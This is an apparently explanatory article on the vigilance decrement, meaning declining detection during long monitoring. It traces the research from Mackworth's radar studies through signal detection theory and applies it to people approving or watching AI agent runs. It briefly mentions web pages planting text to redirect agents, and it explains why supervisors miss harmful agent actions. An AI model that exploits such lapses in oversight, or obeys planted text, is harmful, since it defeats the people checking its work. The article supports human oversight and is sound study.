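# Vigilance decrement in people supervising long autonomous agent runs

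## What is the vigilance decrement, and how was it discovered?

The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to detect fewer rare signals, or respond more slowly, the longer they spend on a monitoring task. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth first measured it in the 1940s, in experiments prompted by wartime concern about radar operators. Psychologists have studied it ever since because air traffic control, factory inspection and hospital monitoring also require people to keep watching a display while little happens.

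People who supervise AI agents now do roughly this kind of work. An agent can run for hours, and almost everything it does is harmless. The practical question is whether someone who has been approving or watching its actions all that time will still notice a harmful one.

### What the supervisor of an agent does

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. It takes an action, uses the result to choose the next one, and continues until it finishes the task or someone stops it. This sequence of actions is called an agent run. The supervisor is the person responsible for noticing and correcting the agent's mistakes, during the run or after it.

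Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to replace an old payment library and repair whatever breaks. The agent searches the code, edits the programmer's files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again, perhaps hundreds of times. Most of these actions are dull, like listing a folder or looking up where a function occurs. A few could do damage, such as deleting a directory that has no backup or copying a password into a file that the whole company can read.

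A browser agent works through web pages, clicking, scrolling, typing and filling in forms to do tasks such as comparing hotel prices or filing an expense claim. It may pay for the wrong booking or enter a customer's details on a site that shouldn't have them. Web pages can also contain text that somebody planted to redirect the agent, and the supervisor may see only that the agent has gone to an unexpected address.

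Many agents can pause for approval before acting. A permission prompt shows the supervisor one proposed action, such as the exact command the agent is about to run, and waits for a yes or no. Long runs can produce many prompts, and each one holds up the work, so agent software commonly also offers auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking about each action. The supervisor can also choose something in between, such as allowing all file reading but requiring a prompt before any deletion.

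Supervision then takes one of three forms, though people mix them. A supervisor can approve each action, which means they must respond to every prompt, and missing a danger means clicking "yes" to it. With auto-approve on, a supervisor can watch the actions live and interrupt when needed, but no response is required, so a miss leaves no trace. Or the supervisor can let the run finish and then review the changed lines of code or the log of pages visited. This lets them set their own pace, but they discover harm such as a deleted directory only after it has happened.

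Live watching looks most like what radar operators did, and the radar operators are where the research began.

### Radar operators and the clock test

During the Second World War, British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay in search of German submarines. A submarine appeared on the radar operator's scope as a small blip. The operators had extensive training and obvious reasons to care about the result. Yet they missed more blips the longer they were on watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on monitoring by tank crews and similar teams. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and Mackworth was commissioned to do it in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

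The Air Force needed to know how long a watch (one unbroken period of monitoring) should last, so Mackworth built a laboratory task that reproduced the monotony of watching a radar scope and little else. A six-inch pointer moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance. Participants had to report each double jump, which was easy to do for five minutes.

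The double jump was the critical signal, the field's term for the rare event that a watcher has to detect. Accounts differ on how rare it was. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Both figures could be right if the 12 in each half-hour all fell within 20 minutes. A two-hour watch had about 7,200 steps, so at 12 per half-hour, 48 of them, or about one in 150, were critical signals.

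Participants caught most of the double jumps at the start. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that their accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then declined slowly over the remaining hour and a half. A steep early loss followed by a long, gradual decline has become the characteristic pattern of the vigilance decrement.

Ten percent may sound mild. It looks worse from the side of the misses. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field's first 75 years, reproduces three curves from different laboratories, all from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In the best of the three, observers detect nearly 85 percent of signals at the start and about 75 percent at the end. Detections have fallen by roughly an eighth. Misses, meanwhile, have gone from 15 in every hundred signals to 25, an increase of two thirds, and in a search for submarines the misses are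 what count. (The other two curves start lower, around 70 percent, and finish only slightly above 50.)

The change is still hard to see in any single watcher. With 12 signals in a half-hour, a rise from 15 to 25 percent missed means going from about two misses to three, which is too small a difference to notice in one operator's afternoon. Detecting it takes many people or many watches, and many signals whose timing the experimenter knows. Mackworth's laboratory had enough of these signals, but a supervisor whose agent does something dangerous once a month does not, and the supervisor's vigilance may decline badly without any sign of it.

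### What restored detection, and what did not

Mackworth also varied the length and conditions of the watch. Some participants did one hour and some did two. Others did two half-hours with a half-hour break in between, and the break fully restored their detection performance.

Two further conditions kept people at the clock for the full two hours but gave them something else to attend to. In the telephone condition, participants watched the pointer while waiting for instructions by phone. Waiting for the call made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply after an hour, when they received the only message, which encouraged them to try harder. In the danger-zone condition, a second board showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a dangerous area after an hour. The experimenter had told participants to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this did not change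 their performance.

Shalev takes the danger-zone result to mean that making people more aware of a task's aims does not relieve the decrement, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one condition. The contrast with the telephone condition is still suggestive, because participants were told to pay attention in both, but only the call helped. The difference may be that the call interrupted the watch from outside, whereas participants already knew the warning about the danger zone and had to act on it by themselves. *The vigilance decrement* also groups the call with the half-hour break as a salient interruption that helped, and lists urging people to be attentive as having no effect. But the call was also an encouragement, so the experiment cannot show whether the interruption or the encouragement helped.

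If the danger-zone result also applied to people supervising agents, it would count against an easy and popular safeguard, which is warning supervisors that the next part of a run is risky and needs special care.

Mackworth published the clock experiments in 1948 in "The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search". A 1950 monograph extended the work to radar and listening tasks. The decline after the first half-hour appeared with both visual and auditory signals. Mackworth also found that giving people feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline.

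Because detection also fell in the listening task, tired eyes can't explain all of the decline, though they may explain some of it. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) pooled the results of 37 studies that used simple visual signals and found larger losses for moving signals than for stationary ones. Teichner attributed the extra loss to eye fatigue, an assumption that none of the pooled data tested directly. For stationary signals, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes, and Teichner considered it a truer picture of failing attention. If the assumption about eye fatigue is correct, the decline measured with a jumping pointer somewhat overstates the loss of attention.

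Teichner also objected that experimenters usually reported one average for each ten, twenty or thirty minutes of a watch, partly because critical signals were so scarce that shorter periods contained too few to give a percentage. A thirty-minute average hides any change within that period. In later work cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, Teichner found that at least half of the final loss had already happened within the first 15 minutes. Performance therefore starts to decline almost at once, and the half-hour figure marks the point by which most of the loss has occurred.

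### What happened to the length of watches

Biographical accounts of Mackworth credit his experiments with a severe cut in radar operators' shifts, which had been eight hours long. The results would support shorter shifts, since a break after thirty minutes had restored performance in full. It is harder to trace how the recommendation reached the squadrons. Mackworth worked in Cambridge at the Applied Psychology Unit of Britain's Medical Research Council. *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit*, a history compiled from old progress reports by the unit's successor, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, says that much of the detail of the unit's defence work is either lost or was inaccessible to the compilers.

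Researchers at the unit saw early on that the problem would outlast the war. Kenneth Craik, its first director, wrote in 1944 that studies of prolonged watch-keeping bore on the best length for work periods in industry. By 1956 Mackworth was arguing that advancing technology was turning people into monitors of complex equipment, and that the need for research on manual skill was dying away. Craik and Mackworth were thinking of factories and military control rooms, but a programmer who used to write code and now watches an agent write it has also gone from doing the work to monitoring it.

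### What counts as a vigilance decrement

Mackworth described vigilance as a "psychological readiness to perceive and respond", and thought that people need not be conscious of it. Hemmerich and colleagues define it more practically as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. The decrement is the loss of that ability with time on the task. It can show up as missed signals or slower responses. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, a study of heart rhythms during monitoring, McGarry, Neilson and colleagues (2023) count either one as a decrement. For a supervisor, a slow response can be as bad as a miss if the agent has already run a wrong command by the time the supervisor notices it.

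When a watcher detects fewer signals, they may have become worse at telling signals from harmless events (a loss of sensitivity), or they may want more evidence before reporting a signal (a stricter response criterion). The drop in detections alone isn't enough to tell which has changed.

Researchers also haven't settled whether every decline over time is the same phenomenon. They can now produce a drop within minutes by using harder tasks, and Shalev leaves open whether this rapid drop has the same cause as the slower one Mackworth found. The slower one may appear only in long, repetitive, boring work. Supervising an agent might produce either, depending on how fast the agent acts and how hard its actions are to judge.

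The word "vigilance" has several meanings. Neurophysiologists use it for a level of wakefulness on a scale from sleep to over-excitement. In medicine it once meant an organism's capacity to reorganise itself after damage. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* contrasts that older sense with Mackworth's, which is much closer to everyday speech. Readers who move between these literatures can easily mistake "vigilance decrement" for a technical name for getting sleepy.

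### Sleepiness, fatigue, distraction and lost skill

Sleepiness, general fatigue, distraction and loss of skill also make people miss things, but they are distinct from the vigilance decrement. An agent's supervisor can suffer from all of them in one evening. They differ mostly in when the misses occur and whether a break gets rid of them.

Sleepiness is distinct from the vigilance decrement. If a developer who has been awake for twenty hours starts a coding agent at two in the morning and approves a destructive command at the third prompt, time on watch cannot be the reason, because the watch has barely begun. Hemmerich and colleagues make a similar distinction. Too little wakefulness impairs vigilance, but the decrement itself is a failure to keep attention on one chosen thing. The two can combine. In *A Simulation Study of the Effects of Sleep Deprivation, Time of Watch*, ship's mates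 stood four-hour watches on a simulated bridge, and lack of sleep appeared to worsen their performance, especially on the afternoon watch. The evidence was thin, with many weak indicators and few strong effects.

The vigilance decrement differs from general fatigue, which builds up over a day of any kind of work. Someone who has sat through six hours of meetings will probably review an agent's changes badly, but would also write a poor email or make arithmetic mistakes. A well-rested supervisor who starts watching a run at nine in the morning could show the vigilance decrement within half an hour. Recovery is also quick, if Mackworth's half-hour break is any guide, while few people would expect a break of that length to cure the effects of a twelve-hour day.

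Distraction draws the watcher's attention away from the display. Suppose a supervisor answers a colleague's message, and during those forty seconds the browser agent submits a form with the wrong bank details. The supervisor would have missed the error as readily in the first minute of the watch as in the ninetieth, because they were not looking. The line between distraction and the decrement is less clear than the other distinctions. *The vigilance decrement* points out that people on a long watch may look away or daydream more as time passes, and that such lapses are difficult to tell from other causes of decline in the data. An interruption that could have come at any time is plain distraction, but lapses that become more common because the watch has gone on so long may help produce the decrement.

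Skill loss develops over months. A programmer who has left all database work to an agent for a year may no longer recognise a dangerous change to a table, and would then approve it even when well rested. Breaks don't restore the skill, but practice might. Teichner mentions two studies in which participants missed considerably fewer signals as they gained experience with the task.

Growing trust is the hardest of these influences to separate from time on watch. People check an automated system less when it has usually been right, which researchers call automation complacency. This depends on the system's record and doesn't necessarily depend on the length of the session, but over a long afternoon with an agent, trust and time on watch increase together. By the two-hundredth prompt, the supervisor has been working for three hours and has seen 199 harmless actions in a row. If the supervisor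 then approves a harmful one, the approval log will show the click and when it happened, but not whether trust or time on watch caused the mistake.

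## How is the decline measured, and what makes it steeper?

A supervisor's hit rate, the share of critical signals they report, means little without their false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events they wrongly report. A supervisor who refused every action an agent proposed would have a hit rate of 100 percent, but the agent would get nothing done.

Vigilance researchers mostly ignored false alarms until the 1960s. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that this had misled them. He suspected that people on a long watch could tell signals from harmless events as well as ever, and had only become less willing to report a signal.

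### Sensitivity and criterion

Broadbent was applying signal detection theory, an account of how people decide whether an uncertain signal is present. In this theory, reporting a critical signal is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a harmless event is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are enough to describe performance, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

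Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe the model behind these numbers. Each event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that it is a signal. Signals usually give more evidence than harmless events, but the amount varies for both, so on a graph they form two overlapping bell curves. The watcher picks a point on the evidence scale, called the response criterion (c), and reports everything above it. The distance between the centres of the two curves is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Raising the criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, whereas hits fall and false alarms rise if the curves move closer together.

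To calculate the two quantities, researchers convert each rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. So z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero puts the criterion midway between the curves, and a positive c means the watcher wants more evidence before reporting.

Suppose a watcher begins by catching 85 percent of signals and wrongly reporting 5 percent of harmless events. An hour later, hits are down to 70 percent and false alarms to 2 percent. Sensitivity (d′) has fallen only slightly, from 1.036 + 1.645 = 2.68 to 0.524 + 2.054 = 2.58, while the response criterion (c) has risen from 0.30 to 0.76. The watcher now misses twice as many signals, almost entirely because of a reduced readiness to report. If only sensitivity had fallen, with c still at 0.30, the same loss of hits would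 have come with a rise in false alarms to about 13 percent.

### Where the criterion ought to be

The best criterion depends on how common signals are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the prevalence, the share of all events that are critical signals, and suppose that correct responses cost nothing. A watcher who wants the lowest total cost should report an event when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a signal as from a harmless event, where

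β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

and the matching criterion is c = ln(β) / d′.

Suppose one event in a hundred is a signal and the watcher from the example has a d′ of 2.68. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, β is 99 and the best c is 1.71. A perfectly rational watcher would then catch only about 35 percent of the signals, because catching more would mean too many false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c drops to zero, and the watcher catches 91 percent of signals but wrongly reports 9 percent of harmless events. In 1,000 agent actions, that would mean stopping about nine of the ten dangerous ones, along with 89 harmless ones.

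The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate from a watcher's c how much worse they treat a miss than a false alarm. At that prevalence, the watcher whose c rose from 0.30 to 0.76 began by acting as if a miss were about 44 times as bad as a false alarm and ended by acting as if it were about 14 times as bad, although nobody had told them that misses now mattered less.

A stricter criterion can be reasonable, because someone who starts a watch expecting plenty of trouble and finds little has good reason to demand more evidence. It becomes dangerous when a single miss could do serious harm. *The vigilance decrement* reviews an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), who showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. They varied the prevalence of these signals from 2 to 36 percent. When signals were common,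 people reported them more readily, with more hits and more false alarms. The criterion became stricter as the watch went on, especially when signals were rare, but d′ didn't change.

### Event rate and memory

Other early experiments did find a loss of sensitivity. In 1963 J. F. Mackworth and Taylor had people watch for brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand, and d′ fell as the watch continued. In the same year Broadbent and Gregory published experiments in which only the criterion moved, but hits hadn't declined in that study, which weakens this evidence. Their 1965 experiment used a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds, with some flashes slightly brighter than the rest, and d′ again held steady.

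J. F. Mackworth found part of the explanation in 1965, also using brighter flashes as signals. Sensitivity fell when the non-signal flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. The decline depended on the event rate, which is the number of events per minute that the watcher has to judge, whether or not they are signals.

In 1977 Parasuraman and Davies sorted the published experiments by four features of the task: whether people watched or listened, how many sources they monitored, how fast events arrived, and whether the judgement depended on memory. The decline depended mainly on the speed of events and the reliance on memory, and much less on the sense involved or the number of sources.

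Parasuraman and Davies distinguished tasks by whether they rely on memory. In a *simultaneous* task, everything needed for the judgement is on the display, as when a supervisor compares the old and new versions of a file side by side. In a *successive* task, the watcher has to compare the event with a standard held in memory, as when a supervisor checks an agent's command against an instruction read an hour earlier. Parasuraman and Davies concluded that sensitivity falls only when the task is successive and events come fast, which in practice meant at least 24 a minute, though even then it didn't always fall.

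Parasuraman tested the idea directly in *Memory load and event rate control sensitivity decrements in sustained attention* (1979). Participants listened to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute periods. In the simultaneous version, each sound was a burst of noise, and the signal was a tone inside the burst. In the successive version, each sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one, so participants had to remember how loud the ordinary tone was. About one sound in 15 was a signal at both speeds. Participants also rated their confidence after every sound, which allowed a better estimate of d′ than yes-or-no answers would.

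Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations, almost certainly because the criterion became stricter. Sensitivity (d′) fell only in the fast successive task. But the simultaneous task also differed in requiring participants to pick a tone out of noise, which could have prevented a drop in sensitivity. A second experiment addressed this objection with pairs of flashing lights. Participants had to notice that both lights had dimmed (successive), that one light was dimmer than the other (simultaneous), or that a small circle had appeared inside one of them (also simultaneous). Hits fell in all three tasks, but sensitivity fell only in the successive one.

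### Signals that are faint, brief or hard to predict

The decline also depends on how noticeable the signal is and how long it stays in view. In his 1971 book *Decision and Stress*, Broadbent concluded from the experiments up to then that detections decline for signals that appear briefly and vanish, but not for signals that remain visible until somebody responds. A dangerous command that scrolls past in an agent's log is a brief signal, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until the supervisor answers.

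McGarry and colleagues treat irregular gaps between events as more demanding than regular ones, and event rates above 40 a minute as more demanding than slower rates. Uncertainty about where a signal will appear also seems to make the task more demanding. In a 1995 experiment by Mouloua and Parasuraman, people watched a stream of capital letters for an occasional lowercase one. The decline was larger when other letters crowded the display and when the lowercase letter could appear at different places away from the centre of vision.

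Researchers distinguish *sensory* judgements, about physical properties such as brightness or length, from *cognitive* ones, about the meaning of symbols such as digits or words. Mouloua and Parasuraman presented their task as cognitive, but Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that the losses were worst where the letters were hardest to see, so eyesight may have limited performance instead.

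### The 1995 meta-analysis

See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) checked the taxonomy against a much larger body of evidence, and added the sensory-cognitive distinction to it. They pooled 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, with 138 experimental conditions. For each condition they took the fall in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last and divided it by a measure of the scatter in the scores. The average effect was 0.71, and in the great majority of conditions sensitivity had gone down. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces the breakdown (its rows add up to 136 conditions, two short of the total):

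| Where the comparison comes from | Event rate | Judgement | Conditions | Mean effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display (simultaneous) | Low | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Display (simultaneous) | Low | Cognitive | 1 | 0.00 |
| Display (simultaneous) | High | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Display (simultaneous) | High | Cognitive | 30 | 0.47 |
| Memory (successive) | Low | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Memory (successive) | Low | Cognitive | 3 | 0.78 |
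| Memory (successive) | High | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
| Memory (successive) | High | Cognitive | 5 | 0.76 |

These results don't fit the rule that sensitivity falls only in fast tasks that load memory. Fast sensory tasks show about the same loss whether or not they load memory. The average loss is largest, at 0.91, in slow tasks with everything on the display, where the rule predicts none, though this average comes from only seven conditions. Among sensory tasks that do load memory, the effect nearly doubles from 0.38 in slow tasks to 0.72 in fast ones, and this comparison agrees best with Parasuraman's experiment.

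See and colleagues found the same unevenness in a regression across the conditions, with event rate mattering a great deal in only some kinds of task. From the slowest event rates to the fastest, the predicted effect rose from almost nothing to about 1.0 for sensory judgements from memory, and it rose to about 0.5 for cognitive judgements on the display. For sensory judgements on the display and cognitive judgements from memory, faster events went with slightly smaller losses. Judging an agent's commands against remembered instructions is a cognitive judgement from memory, and only eight of the conditions in the table are of that kind.

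An effect size of 0.71 also doesn't directly measure how many more signals people missed. The psychologist John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, estimated in 1977 that when experiments did find a significant fall in d′, it was around 20 percent. If d′ fell that much for the watcher in the earlier example and the criterion stayed the same, hits would drop from 85 percent to about 78 percent, half the drop that the criterion shift caused in that example.

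Memory demands may also make the decline look steeper than it is, because remembering takes time. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, had 57 students play air traffic controllers for 40 minutes, judging a pair of coloured letters every two seconds. Some students had to report any pair that differed in letter or colour. Others had to report one particular combination from memory, a red "p" with a blue "d". A ten-minute pretest adjusted how long the letters stayed on the screen for each student, so that both groups began at a similar level. The memory group's performance declined more steeply than the other group's only when the researchers applied a response deadline in their analysis and counted late answers as misses. That deadline was artificial, but late responses can be real misses for a supervisor watching a live agent.

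### How soon the decline begins

Estimates of when the decline begins range from about half an hour in Mackworth's clock test to about five minutes in more demanding tasks. The usual example is a 1983 experiment by Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang, in which people looked for zeros in a stream of blurred digits. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe an even faster decline in the Continuous Temporal Expectancy Task, where detection falls within three minutes. Images in this task change every 800 milliseconds, and the watcher has to report the occasional one that stays for 1,120 milliseconds.

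Detection can decline even when targets aren't very rare. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) reports that detection declined reliably among 56 people who did a version of the same task with 10, 15 or 20 percent of images as targets.

Teichner's objection to thirty-minute averages also applies to shorter blocks. If people's performance declines within five minutes, a ten-minute first block already includes some of the decline, so comparing it with later blocks understates the total loss. Gyles and colleagues use four-minute blocks for this reason.

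The onset also depends on what researchers measure. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people across two experiments respond to targets while doing a driving-based tracking task for about 12 minutes. Different measures of performance began to decline at different times, particularly when targets came quickly. They also warn that practice can hide an early decline, because people may improve at a complicated task even as their attention to it worsens. For that reason, a supervisor in the first week with a new agent might show no measured decline.

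### When there are almost no false alarms

d′ is calculated from hits and false alarms, but watchers in many experiments make hardly any false alarms. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that this undermines much of the evidence for lost sensitivity. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms. If false alarms are already at zero, only hits can fall, and d′ drops as it would if sensitivity had declined.

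Suppose a watcher's true sensitivity (d′) stays at 4.0 while the criterion rises from 0.5 to 1.0 between two blocks. The hit rate falls from 93 to 84 percent, and the true false-alarm rate falls from 0.6 to 0.1 percent. But with only 100 harmless events in each block, the watcher may well make no false alarms in either. The z-score of a zero rate is minus infinity, so the researcher has to substitute a small number, such as half a false alarm, in both blocks. The estimated d′ then drops from about 4.1 to 3.6, only because the counts are too small to show the fall in the false-alarm rate.

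Thomson and colleagues also ran an experiment to show this. Participants saw words one at a time and reported those that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the second group, some of those objects were replaced with lures, creatures without four legs, which appeared as often as the targets and prompted false alarms. Both groups seemed to lose sensitivity when the researchers analysed all the responses together, but when they compared only targets with lures, the loss disappeared and the stricter criterion remained.

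In their reply, *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings*, Fraulini and colleagues (2017) dispute the theory and methods behind this argument. The historical review *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson and colleagues passed over large parts of the literature, and it calls rejecting sensitivity loss entirely unwarranted. That seems fair for studies with plenty of false alarms, such as Mackworth and Taylor's, but less so for modern short tests. Simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles (2021) found that A′, a common substitute for d′, falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity is constant. A measure that adds half a response to every count did much better, though no correction can recover a change in false alarms that didn't show up in the counts.

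An approval log would have the same problem. If a supervisor almost never refuses harmless actions and starts refusing fewer dangerous ones, the log can't show whether they have stopped recognising danger or become more reluctant to object.

### Separating lapses from lost sensitivity

Sometimes the watcher isn't paying attention at all, a possibility Jerison and Pickett raised in 1963. A person who has looked away or begun to daydream reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall. Suppose the watcher who started with 85 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms drifts off during 18 of every 100 events and performs as before during the rest. Hits fall to 70 percent and false alarms to 4 percent. The calculated d′ falls from 2.68 to 2.26, and c rises from 0.30 to 0.61. Both changes are spurious, because the watcher's sensitivity and criterion are unchanged whenever they are paying attention.

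With only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, nobody can work out sensitivity, criterion and lapses separately. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, got round this by using signals of varying strength. A psychometric curve plots how often people report a signal against how strong it is, and usually has the shape of a stretched S. Each possible cause changes a different part of it:

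- A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, so that people need a stronger signal before they report it.
- A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep.
- Lapses lower the top of the curve, because people miss even signals that nobody could overlook while attending.
- Guesses during lapses raise the bottom, where there is little or nothing to report.

The third of these, lapses of attention, is the easiest to apply outside a laboratory. A supervisor who approves a command to delete an entire home directory probably wasn't reading, and a slightly stricter criterion for flagging problems is unlikely to explain the approval.

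McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a watch by 99 young adults and found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses in the last block. Later work has supported the changes in criterion and lapses better than the loss of sensitivity. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023) reports those three changes in an online task. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez applied the method to a large existing set of results in which sensitivity had seemed to fall, and found more lapses instead.

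A more recent experiment, reported in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026), used conditions designed to reveal any loss of sensitivity. In it, 356 people judged whether the gap between two small marks was wider than a set amount, 40 times a minute, with moving visual noise over the display. Over time, people became more reluctant to report a wide gap, lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often while lapsing. The statistical comparison gave decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. When the researchers reanalysed an earlier study that had reported such a loss, they traced it to a badly specified model. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached the same conclusion about sensitivity with a different task.

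Researchers who use the older formula still find large declines. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, a 2026 study, d′ fell by 1.09 standardised units over 18 minutes in people who received no feedback, at 50 events a minute. But lapses can also lower d′, as the example above shows, so this result doesn't establish a loss of sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe the field's recent shift from the classic measures towards psychometric curves. On present evidence, a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses account for most of the decline in detections. A true loss of sensitivity accounts for at most a smaller part, perhaps only in particular tasks.

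Almost all of this evidence comes from sensory judgements, and results for cognitive ones are much less consistent. In experiments from 1984, Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits and found that detection fell over time when the rule for a signal was simple, but rose when the rule was more complicated. Other researchers failed to reproduce the rise.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley tried to build a cognitive task that suits the theory better, and their task resembles supervising software. They asked 180 people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, each showing the activity on one server. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, with enough overlap that no single reading was conclusive. Participants had to judge the four numbers together and press a key if the activity looked malicious. It was malicious 20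 percent of the time.

Over 12 minutes, hits fell by about one percentage point, too little to be clear evidence of a decline. Estimated lapses rose from 5 to 7 percent of trials, but participants also became slightly better at judging the average, which offset some of the loss. The criterion didn't move, perhaps because the instructions had given everyone an explicit dividing line of 500 that they could remember. If so, a supervisor with a written rule, such as refusing any command that touches files outside the project folder, may keep a steadier criterion than one who relies on a general sense of danger.

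Judgements about symbols may still be prone to the decrement. The task Gyles and colleagues used lasted only twelve minutes, and one event in five was a signal. They contrast their result with a 2019 experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, which also used digits but made no more than 2 percent of events signals. The hit rate in that experiment dropped by roughly 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. The two tasks also differed in other ways, including the arithmetic involved, so the rarity of signals can't explain all of the difference. But the share of actions in an agent run that are dangerous is likely to be closer to 2 percent than to 20 percent.

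## Why does detection fall over a watch?

People tend to describe a vigilance task as tiring and stressful after finishing it. The longer the task goes on, the more often people asked during it say they are thinking about something else. *Overload* theories focus on the tiredness and hold that watching is hard work that uses up attention. The wandering thoughts are the starting point for *underload* theories, which hold that watching is too dull to keep anyone's attention. Newer theories try to explain both, usually by treating attention as something people redirect rather than use up.

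The five main accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Why detection falls | Harder task | Reward | Rest | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | A limited mental resource runs down | Steeper decline | Better detection throughout, but an equally steep decline | Restores detection | Become rarer |
| Mindlessness | Monotony makes responses automatic | Gentler decline, if the task is more absorbing | Gentler decline | Helps by breaking the monotony | No clear prediction |
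| Mind-wandering | Attention moves to the watcher's own thoughts | Gentler decline, if the task is more absorbing | Gentler decline | Helps by interrupting the drift | Become more common |
| Resource control | Control over attention weakens | Steeper decline, because less attention is spare | Gentler decline, if it strengthens control | Helps if control recovers | Become more common |
| Opportunity cost | Other uses of attention become more attractive | Steeper decline, because less room remains for other thoughts | Gentler decline, if the reward still lies ahead | Helps by letting people do something else | Become more common |

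Only depletion theory makes a firm prediction about rest. For the other four, the prediction is an inference from the mechanism.

### Resource depletion

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews made the best-known case for overload in 2008, when they argued that vigilance is stressful and demands hard mental work. On this account, every judgement draws on a limited pool of attentional resources. Because events keep arriving, the pool can't refill during the watch, and the watcher has fewer resources left for each new event. People may use more of the pool from the start if they are offered a reward, but the reward can't stop it from draining.

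*Self-control enhances vigilance performance in temporally irregular tasks* counts studies using the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's workload, among the main evidence for the theory. Reports of strain count against the view that watching a clock hand is undemanding. But they don't show that any mental resource has run out, because forcing oneself to attend to something boring is also unpleasant work.

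*Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes experiments by Hitchcock, Shaw and their colleagues in which blood flowed more slowly to the brain as detection declined. Blood carries glucose, the brain's main fuel, so the slower flow looks like a dwindling fuel supply. But it might instead have slowed because people had stopped trying and their brains needed less fuel.

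The main difficulty with the theory is defining the resource. *Individual differences in brain attention networks* calls resource theory the leading explanation of vigilance, but says resources are hard to define and measure. If falling detection is the only sign that the resource has run low, the theory can explain any decline after the fact. Guidetti and colleagues propose a physical candidate, glycogen, a store of sugar in the cells that support neurons. Hemmerich and colleagues are more cautious, citing reports that low blood sugar has no effect on sustained attention. Glycogen might make up the shortfall, but they think a causal role is not yet established for either blood sugar or glycogen.

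Harder tasks often produce steeper declines, as the theory predicts, but there are exceptions. Guidetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Desmond and colleagues in which people judged the sizes of digits. Performance fell more steeply when they compared two digits on the screen than when they had to remember the size of the previous pair.

A recent experiment also found no evidence that relying on memory makes performance worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 adults judging pairs of vertical lines in 1,600 trials over two days, with one pair in ten a critical signal. In one version people compared the two lines with each other, and in the other they compared both with a remembered length. The researchers had used pilot tests to make the two versions equally hard to see. They expected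 more false alarms in the memory version but found fewer. Accuracy fell from 91 percent in the first quarter to 89 percent afterwards, with no significant difference between the versions. Their computer simulations suggest that people prepare for the judgement by recalling the length before each pair appears. If so, some mental work may help a watcher stay on the task.

### Mindlessness and mind-wandering

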